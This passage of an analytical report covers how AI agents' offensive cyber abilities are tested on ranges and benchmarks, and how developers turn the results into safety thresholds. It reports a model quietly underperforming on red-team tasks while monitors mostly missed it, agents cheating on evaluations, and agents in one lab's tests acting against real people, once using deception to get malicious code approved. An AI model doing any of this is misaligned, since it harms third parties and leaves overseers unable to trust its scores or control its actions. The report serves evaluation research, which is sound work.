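People also have to check the results. Two versions of ARTEMIS each submitted 11 findings, of which 82% were valid for one version and 55% for the other. Eight of the 13 scaffolds that Peng and colleagues tested reported an incorrect flag on at least one challenge. An attacker can automate some of this checking, but running 30 campaigns still means making 30 sets of decisions. If human work takes up 1% to 14% of the time, as in the timed examples from GTG-1002, one operator could supervise about 7 to 100 campaigns, provided they did not all need attention at once.

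### Whether anyone tests parallel campaigns

The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will increase the scale of attacks as well as their speed. Martin quotes its chief executive, Richard Horne, as warning that attackers can now exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable". Yet no published evaluation appears to measure many campaigns at once. Lin and colleagues complained in 2025 that comparisons of agents with people missed the gains from running many agents. Their study measured parallel work, but only inside one organisation.

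RangeBench, with its 287 distinct attack chains, could supply part of a test of parallel campaigns, because its results already show how outcomes vary across networks. But its runs are separate, each with its own limit and no shared operator. A parallel test would give one operator a fixed sum of money, a few hours of working time and 30 different networks, and count how many it compromised. Repeating the test with defenders who warn each other after the first intrusion would show how far an attacker's early failures protect the remaining targets.

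## Why long tests are hard to run and interpret

A test on thirty networks with live defenders would take a lot of work, and even tests on a single network leave much doubt about what their results mean. More runs would remove some of that doubt, but the rest comes from how testers set up a range, score the agents and keep them away from real systems.

### Small samples

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, but its true success rate may be far from 30%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates. The usual exact method sets the lower limit at the rate where a model would have a 2.5% chance of doing at least this well, and the upper limit at the rate where it would have a 2.5% chance of doing no better than this. For twelve successes in twelve attempts, the lower limit is the solution of *p*^12 = 0.025, or about 74%.

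| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version, on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version, on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| Any model that fails all ten attempts | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

The last row matters for safety decisions because a model that failed every attempt could still have a true success rate of almost a third. The ranges in the first two rows overlap so much that they give little evidence of improvement. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time.

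More runs would fix this at a modest price. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, a tester needs about 40 attempts with each. That would cost $3,400 per model at the $85 AISI paid per attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. To show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 95% of the time on Zero Energy, AISI would need 72 successes in a row, which would cost about $12,000. Time may be a tighter limit than money. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so forty runs one after another would take about ten weeks, and running them all at once would require forty copies of the network.

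AISI has released a tool called optstop that adds runs where the uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable. Testers have to set the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping whenever the results look good will overstate the success rate.

Repeating a test on one network is weak evidence of how a model would perform on another. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as their test tasks, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. If the Zero Energy result is counted as one success in one try, it is compatible with GPT-6.2 Astra being able to take over anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of similar networks. Even that range would be valid only if AISI had picked the network at random.

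Statisticians have a formula for how much information repeated runs carry when they share a setting:

effective number of runs = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*N* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number on each network, and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes of runs on the same network are, from 0 (no more similar than on different networks) to 1 (always the same). In the Incalmo results, most networks had either five successes or none, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.5 or more. If *ρ* is 0.5, a tester learns about as much about a new network from ten runs on each of three ranges as from five or six runs on separate networks.

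The remedy is to spread the runs over more networks, which evaluators must first build. AISI had only two of these networks, or ranges, in May 2026, so it left them out of its time-horizon estimates. The problem is smaller for its CTF tasks because there are dozens of different ones, though AISI gives recent models only about five runs on these.

### What a failure can mean

A model may fail a range only because it ran out of tokens. AISI expects that performance on its ranges would keep improving beyond the limit of 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, which gain the most from larger budgets. The cap therefore probably holds back new models more than old ones and makes progress look slower than it is. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the caps changes how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move.

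A rough extrapolation shows how much a token cap can lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so a tenfold larger budget added about six steps. If another tenfold increase did the same, Opus 4.6 would average 22 steps with a billion tokens, matching what Mythos Preview averaged in April with 100 million. Each attempt would cost about $850. The pattern might not continue, for instance if Opus 4.6 reached a step it can't do at any budget.

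AISI publishes a curve of steps completed against tokens used, which is more useful than a single total because it shows whether an agent was still advancing when its tokens ran out. Testers can also estimate results for smaller budgets without more runs by looking up where each long run stood after, for example, 10 million tokens. This isn't quite the same as a separate test at each budget, because an agent that knows its budget may pace itself differently. AISI also shades the area between the best and worst run. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows as testers add runs, this band tends to widen.

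The scaffold can hide ability in the same way, and AISI says its own simple scaffold lowers success rates. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, ranked models on its Cyber Weapon Index. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, an inexpensive scaffold then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk" and that testers should look at the model, scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy together. The company works for the US government and uses its findings to argue for urgent action, so it has some interest in an alarming result, but its conclusion is consistent with the Incalmo experiment.

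Testing each model with several scaffolds multiplies the number of runs. With three scaffolds, five networks and ten attempts per combination, testing one model takes 150 runs, which cost nearly $13,000 at $85 a run. An attacker might still build a scaffold that works better than all three.

Models sometimes fail tasks because they refuse to do them. The Next Web reports that one model in Booz Allen's tests declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version of the same model tuned for security work carried it out. Testers can usually spot a refusal in the record of the run, but low effort is harder to see. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on some internal tasks, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A high score is therefore much stronger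 evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that the model lacks it.

### Credit for unfinished attacks

The average number of completed steps doesn't show how those steps are distributed across attempts. On a 32-step range, one model might stop after step 16 in all ten attempts, while another might complete all 32 steps in five attempts and fail at the first step in the other five. Both average 16 steps, but only the second model has taken over the network.

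Counting steps also treats them as equally hard. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, an average of about 38 minutes per step, but one step may take five minutes and another several hours. Testers could weight each step by expert time, but they would have to pay experts to work through the whole attack, and expert time is only a rough guide to how hard a step is for a model.

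Evaluators can use fewer resources by reporting, for each step, the share of attempts that got past it among those that reached it. If ten attempts reach step 11 and two get past, readers can see where the obstacle is. But only those two attempts can provide evidence of how hard the remaining 21 steps are.

Step counts are also hard to interpret when there is more than one route to the goal. Suppose a range based on Marlock has eight checkpoints, and on the second machine an agent finds a forgotten password that opens the design server directly, so it reaches the goal after three checkpoints. Scoring this as 3 out of 8 would make a complete success look like a poor attempt, while scoring it as 8 out of 8 would count five checkpoints the agent never passed.

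On Zero Energy nobody planned a route, so there are no checkpoints to count. A tester could instead count what the agent controls, such as machines, accounts and administrator rights. This works for any route, but an agent that takes over dozens of unimportant machines may score higher than one that controls only two and is about to succeed. A tester could also count broad stages. Booz Allen divides an attack into seven, including credential access and lateral movement. Most attacks on a company network would pass through most of these stages, but seven are too few to show small improvements.

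On FrontierCyber, Irregular gives the model an objective that testers can verify instead of a planned route. This is the cleanest solution, but a count of solved challenges doesn't measure how far a model got on the ones it failed. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the Elite challenges, so the count doesn't show whether Astra came closer than Sol.

### Errors, short cuts and unrealistic networks

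A mistake in the setup can raise or lower a score. The mistake on Zero Energy gave the agents extra access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a mistake AISI made in July 2026 that had the opposite effect. In some runs on a cyber range, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond what the testers intended. AISI is now adding checks that each task has a correct description and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. The second check is impossible on a range like Zero Energy, which has no intended route.

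Longer runs are also more likely to be interrupted by a fault. AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy. Counting it as a failure would have lowered the bottom of the confidence interval from 72% to 62%. Excluding a run is fair if the fault was unrelated to how the run was going. But a struggling agent takes longer and is therefore more likely to meet a fault, so a tester who discards many interrupted runs may mostly be discarding runs in which the agent was struggling.

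Agents also take shortcuts that have nothing to do with the ability being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Roughly, an agent cheats when it gets the score without doing the task, for example by looking up a published solution. Cheating is hard to define in security because attacking a system means doing something its designers didn't intend. It helps to ask whether an attacker could do the same thing at a real company. Marlock's attacker could use a forgotten password but could not read the answer in the tester's files. Deciding what counts as cheating can greatly change the result, as it did for METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

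To make that decision, someone has to read what the agent did. AISI offers an open-source tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to look at closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. A fifteen-hour run still leaves a very long record. Testers can have another model read it first, but then they need to know how often that model misses something.

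Planted flaws may make a range too easy. The Next Web reports that every model in Booz Allen's tests scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, while nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library. This suggests caution about applying results from planted paths to networks that have none. It doesn't show that models can't succeed on genuine flaws, because the comparison covers only one flaw of each kind and GPT-6 Astra has since found unknown flaws in Chrome's V8. Other simplifications, such as the lack of employees to trick, lower the score. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so testers can't correct a score for them.

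An agent may work out that it is in a test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. An agent that knows it is on a range might be more reckless than it would be on a real network, or it might hold back.

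### Keeping agents away from real systems

A range is more realistic if the agent can use the internet, because human attackers download tools and look things up. AISI used to allow this. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs across an old range and a new one, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI found 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent used deception to try to get malicious code approved for a public software project. A maintainer noticed and refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

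Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. Testers restore the network between runs so that each agent starts fresh, but they can't do the same for the internet. One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, which is a safety problem as well as a statistical one.

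AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, faulty prompts that made the task look impossible in some runs, and the lack of any instruction to leave real people alone. The prompts were only part of the cause, since some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

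The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as warning that detection alone after an incident "will not be enough".

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work after it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving an agent internet access. On Zero Energy, AISI kept internet access off throughout, according to Thesis9.

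The pause itself caused a problem, because it lasted about two months and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra during that time. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow by about a third in two months.

Removing internet access also changes what a range measures. An agent without it can't fetch a missing tool or read about an unfamiliar product, so it may do worse than an attacker's agent would. But it also can't look up a published solution, which makes a success easier to trust. The Astra models built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, perhaps partly because they couldn't download any. Testers can restore some realism by putting copies of common tools and manuals inside the closed network, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need.

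AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests with a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate the entire scenario in place of real machines, so the agent's actions can't reach a real system. This setup is suited to testing what an agent would try, but it can't show whether an attack would work, because a language model simulating a server may not respond as the real server would.

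Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Testers often switch off some of those safeguards for capability tests anyway. The guidance recommends limited permissions, credentials that testers can quickly revoke, and practice in shutting a test down. These precautions take staff time, but most don't make the simulated network less realistic.

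### How long a range stays useful

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost about $2,000 in total, so almost all of the expense must have gone into building the network.

Long tests are hard to run partly because models improve so quickly. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete slightly more than doubles during the five months spent building a range. If designers want the range to last another year after that, they have to aim for a task about twelve times as long as the best models can complete when work begins (2^(17/4.7) ≈ 12). They can't test it on a model, because no model is good enough yet. Twelve may also be too low, because the doubling time was estimated from narrow tasks and later models have improved faster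 than it predicted. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year.

A solved range is still useful for testing weaker models. Kimi K3 rarely finished The Last Ones, so the range could still measure progress among open-weight models after Mythos Preview had solved it.

Testers can also make an existing range harder, as AISI plans to do by adding active defences. This should take less work than designing a new network, and if testers could switch the defences on one at a time, they would be able to raise the difficulty in steps. After each change, however, new results can't be compared with earlier ones unless testers run the older models again.

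Buying a range can also save time. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and can host many copies at once. But a scenario that many customers share seems more likely to end up in training data than one that AISI keeps private, and nothing obvious would stop a developer from buying it to train on.

Automatic range building would help most with the shortage of networks. Evaluators would learn much more about how a model handles unfamiliar networks from one run on each of RangeFactory's 287 attack chains than from hundreds of runs on The Last Ones. The chains are less varied than their number suggests, because they reuse flaws. Each chain has three vulnerable machines, and all the chains draw on the same 239 flaws, so the average flaw must appear in three or four chains.

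It would do less to keep tests difficult, because every network that RangeFactory builds has a planted path made of public flaws. Kimi K3 already got through more than half of the networks when it was told which flaws to use, and a model that learned to exploit all 239 flaws might get through almost any network built from them. Testers could keep adding newly disclosed flaws, as OpenAI did for its newer version of ExploitBench, but they would need a working exploit for each one to confirm that a chain can be completed.

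AI agents might be able to build harder ranges by securing a network before another agent attacks it. But the defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* protected one network by making every server unreachable, so an automatic builder would have to check that the company's simulated employees could still do their jobs.

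## How test results become safety decisions

Developers have to decide how to release a model before better ranges are available. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, almost three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. If OpenAI would have made the same decision with those results, the gap in its testing did little harm in that case.

### OpenAI's two conditions

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two capability thresholds for cyber, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

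A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats both conditions unchanged. The first concerns skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and the second concerns orchestration, since a model given only a goal must choose the stages, connect them and recover when one fails.

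Neither condition sets a minimum speed or a minimum number of organisations the model must be able to attack at once. "Many" in the first condition refers to the systems the model can produce exploits for. Someone with exploits for fifty products might still attack one company at a time, and a single exploit for a popular browser could work against thousands of companies.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the risk OpenAI attaches to this is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. But the Astra card names only two tests that OpenAI had used to assess High capability, an internal set of CTF tasks and an exploit benchmark called CVE-Bench. OpenAI has now retired both because they are saturated. Premise 2 therefore describes the testing for High quite well, because the tests covered single targets even though the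 threshold was about scaling up operations.

Speed can be part of a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the clock time it took in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum lists a cyber threshold from Meta under which a model must exploit critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them". Meta's threshold therefore depends on the model's speed relative to defenders, but it doesn't specify a number of hours.

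### The Astra decision

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal test results. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

Before it was sure that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold. Two days later, it released the model with what it considered sufficient safeguards and limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a smaller group of users.

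The table shows the main evidence from the system card, with AISI's later range result in the last row.

| Evidence | Kind | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, its newer version and ExploitGym | Exploit benchmarks | Higher scores than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three |
| SRE-Bench | Working out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% solved within four attempts, against 68.7% for Sol |
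| Sandbox Bench | 22 CTF-style tasks, nearly all based on zero-days | 10 solved, against 1 for Sol |
| Browser and operating-system tests | Real software, with experts supervising | Working zero-day attacks on both |
| FrontierCyber | Real products, tested by Irregular | 86 of 226 challenges solved |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage scenarios, tested by Irregular | 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once |
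| Zero Energy, published in December | Cyber range | Success in all 11 completed runs |

Before Astra's release, only CyScenarioBench tested it on whole multi-stage attacks. Most of the other evidence concerned finding or exploiting flaws, as does OpenAI's explanation of the decision. In the *Safety overview* (2026), the Critical rating means Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. This closely follows the first condition, but the overview gives no separate finding on the second.

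#### What the experts contributed

The browser and operating-system tests bear most directly on the first condition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends.

Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra went from ordinary user rights to full control within 12 hours.

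These tests ran agents in parallel and recorded clock time, although neither is part of the threshold. Astra could run up to 64 subagents at once. If all 64 had worked for the full 29 hours, the first browser attack would have taken about 1,850 agent-hours. An attacker with fewer agents might have needed much longer, so clock time is a poor measure of cost unless we also know how many agents were working.

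Irregular's conclusion seems to conflict with OpenAI's. Irregular found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Irregular's tests, Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain such an attack. In OpenAI's test, Astra also got through the sandbox.

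The difference may come from the test conditions, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and many subagents, while Irregular kept the model off the public internet. The two organisations may also define "hardened" differently, and the Frontier Model Forum notes limited consensus on what counts as best-practice security.

Deciding what counted as "many" also required judgement. OpenAI's experts tested one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's results added mobile phones and databases, but no test score can establish whether that list is long enough. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

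#### What Zero Energy added

Zero Energy supplied much better evidence on the second condition, because Astra was given only an objective and had to devise its own attack. But a strict reader could still doubt that the network was a hardened target, given the unintended access, the disabled protections and the lack of human defenders.

The result could not have raised Astra's classification, because Critical is the highest level and meeting one condition is enough to reach it. The result would have mattered more if Astra had failed the browser and operating-system tests, because OpenAI would then have had to judge the second condition mainly from Irregular's ten scenarios.

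The range results also separated the models as the earlier decision had. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High, failed every run on Zero Energy. The exploit evidence and the range results therefore both indicated that the same model was more dangerous, but this compares only two models.

### Anthropic and Google

According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's cyber threshold in January 2026 covered the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. One of its examples was "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions", which is closer to a campaign than anything in OpenAI's first condition. Anthropic introduced a new version of its policy in February, so the January wording may no longer apply. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports and rules for their external review.

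Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview resembled the Astra decision. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the cyber part of the model's system card, reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of nearly all existing cyber benchmarks and could find zero-days and develop working exploits for them with little human steering. Anthropic restricted the model to vetted partners because of these abilities. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, so the range result again agreed with the exploit evidence.

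Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a much broader threshold. A model reaches this critical level if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to identify models that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, reports in its summary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that this earlier Gemini model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

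| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Critical: zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets | January 2026 wording: significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Tests | For Astra: exploit benchmarks, expert-led tests and Irregular's scenarios | For Mythos Preview: cyber benchmarks and zero-day discovery | "Early warning" evaluations, compared with an alert threshold |
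| Orchestration | In the second condition | Given as an example | Not named |
| Operational tempo | Not named in the cyber thresholds | Not named | Not named |
| Parallelism | Not in Critical, though High mentions scaling | Not named | Not named |

Google's wording could still cover tempo and parallelism, because a model that lets attackers run ten times as many campaigns raises expected harm even if each campaign is ordinary. But outsiders can't tell which test result would cross Google's threshold. OpenAI's wording is easier to check but leaves out more.

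Google also considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. That conclusion depends on how Google compares the models. Two models might complete the same attacks, one for $20 and the other for $400. They would look equally capable in a test that counts only successes, but an attacker with a fixed budget could make twenty times as many attempts with the cheaper one.

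In its published threat model for Astra, OpenAI assesses risk at the level of whole campaigns and asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. It also considers users who split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. So tempo and parallelism can influence the choice of safeguards even though OpenAI's threshold doesn't mention them.

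### Costs at each stage of an attack

A developer could also measure how much time, effort or skill a model saves attackers at each stage. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a way to do this. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. They argue that the greatest danger from AI is that it could make these stages quick and easy.

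An example shows why the choice of stage matters. Suppose an attacker can get into Marlock Pumps with either a new exploit or a stolen password. Model A cuts the time it takes to build an exploit by 90%. Model B can't build exploits but cuts the time for every other stage by 90%.

| | With a new exploit | With a stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the company | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Building the exploit | 100 hours | None |
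| Moving through the network | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Finding and taking the designs | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Total without AI | 150 hours | 50 hours |
| Total with model A | 60 hours | 50 hours |
| Total with model B | 105 hours | 5 hours |

An exploit benchmark would rank model A far above model B, which would be right for an attacker who needs a new exploit. But model A doesn't help an attacker who already has a password, while model B cuts that attack from 50 hours to 5. In 500 hours, this attacker could run 100 campaigns instead of 10. Many of the recorded intrusions relied on stolen credentials or known weaknesses, so attackers who don't need a new exploit are not rare.

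Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long a model takes compared with a person or ordinary tools, and whether it can repeat a task across several targets. These are close to measures of tempo and parallelism, but the results they report are success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 private challenges, with 30 commands allowed on each. They conclude that AI at that time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, but success rates are weak evidence for that.

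The bottlenecks may also change as models improve. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on tasks that involved avoiding detection (40%) and worst on exploiting vulnerabilities (6.25%). In Irregular's narrow tests of GPT-6 Astra, the order was reversed, with avoiding detection the weakest. The tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a developer that chose its tests from a 2025 list of bottlenecks might now be focusing on the wrong stages of an attack.

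### How much AI helps people

Most of these tests measure what a model does by itself, whereas an uplift study measures how much a model helps a person. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift study at RAND for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels attempted three attack chains. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

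Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which the researchers interpret as AI helping them get started.

An effect can be large even when the result is not statistically significant. If 30% of novices could finish the easiest chain without AI, a study would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 18 percentage points. This study had fewer than 80 people in each group, counting all skill levels.

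The same is true of speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. If the novices' figure were accurate and applied to a real attack, it would raise the attacker's chance of finishing first from 62% to 78% in the earlier race between an attacker who needs 15 hours and defenders who need 24. However, the comparison includes only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished.

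Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The study therefore shows what people could do with the public versions of models that are now more than a year old, not what a novice could do with a current agent that runs most of an attack by itself. A developer that relied on it today would probably underestimate the help available. Relying only on agent tests would miss the difficulties people have in using a model.

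### Whether the gap changes decisions

For the most capable models, the gap has probably made little difference so far. Exploit evidence led OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict Astra and Mythos Preview, and range tests later showed that both could run long attacks. Exploit benchmarks are also quicker to set up than ranges, so they can give earlier warning.

A precautionary rule also helps. OpenAI began to act when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, and Google's alert threshold has a similar purpose. A test used this way doesn't have to measure campaigns directly, as long as its scores rise before the ability to run campaigns becomes dangerous.

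But early safeguards hinder defenders, who sometimes need an exploit to check whether a flaw is serious. OpenAI reports that Astra completed only 2.4% of test requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the default safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for approved defenders. If exploit scores trigger strict safeguards long before a model can run a dangerous campaign, defenders outside the programme lose useful help for little benefit.

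Exploit tests also affect which safeguards a company thinks are working. When outside testers find a way to bypass Astra's safeguards, OpenAI uses ExploitBench to help judge how serious the bypass is. A bypass that helped an attacker move through Marlock's network with a stolen password, but didn't help with browser exploits, could look less serious than it is. OpenAI reduces this problem by also checking how much forbidden behaviour each bypass unlocks.

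The gap matters more for models below the top threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. By then, GTG-1002 had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The case shows that models of that generation could already support a multi-target campaign. It doesn't prove that OpenAI set its threshold too high, because Claude is another company's model and people had built much of the system around it. Kimi K3 completed a cyber range but no full exploit, so a decision based on exploit scores alone would also have missed its danger to poorly protected companies.

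Critical is also the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework. GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. OpenAI could respond to such a change with stronger safeguards, but no higher threshold requires it to.

Developers can reply that their frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, and that ordinary attacks fall outside them. If an average attack costs its victim $1 million, it would take 200,000 successful attacks to cause $200 billion of damage, roughly the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's definition, and thirty campaigns would fall far short of that. But a model that makes ordinary attacks much cheaper could bring total damage closer to that threshold without producing a new exploit. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to define help spread across many novice attackers, compared with help that lets one attacker cause a disaster.
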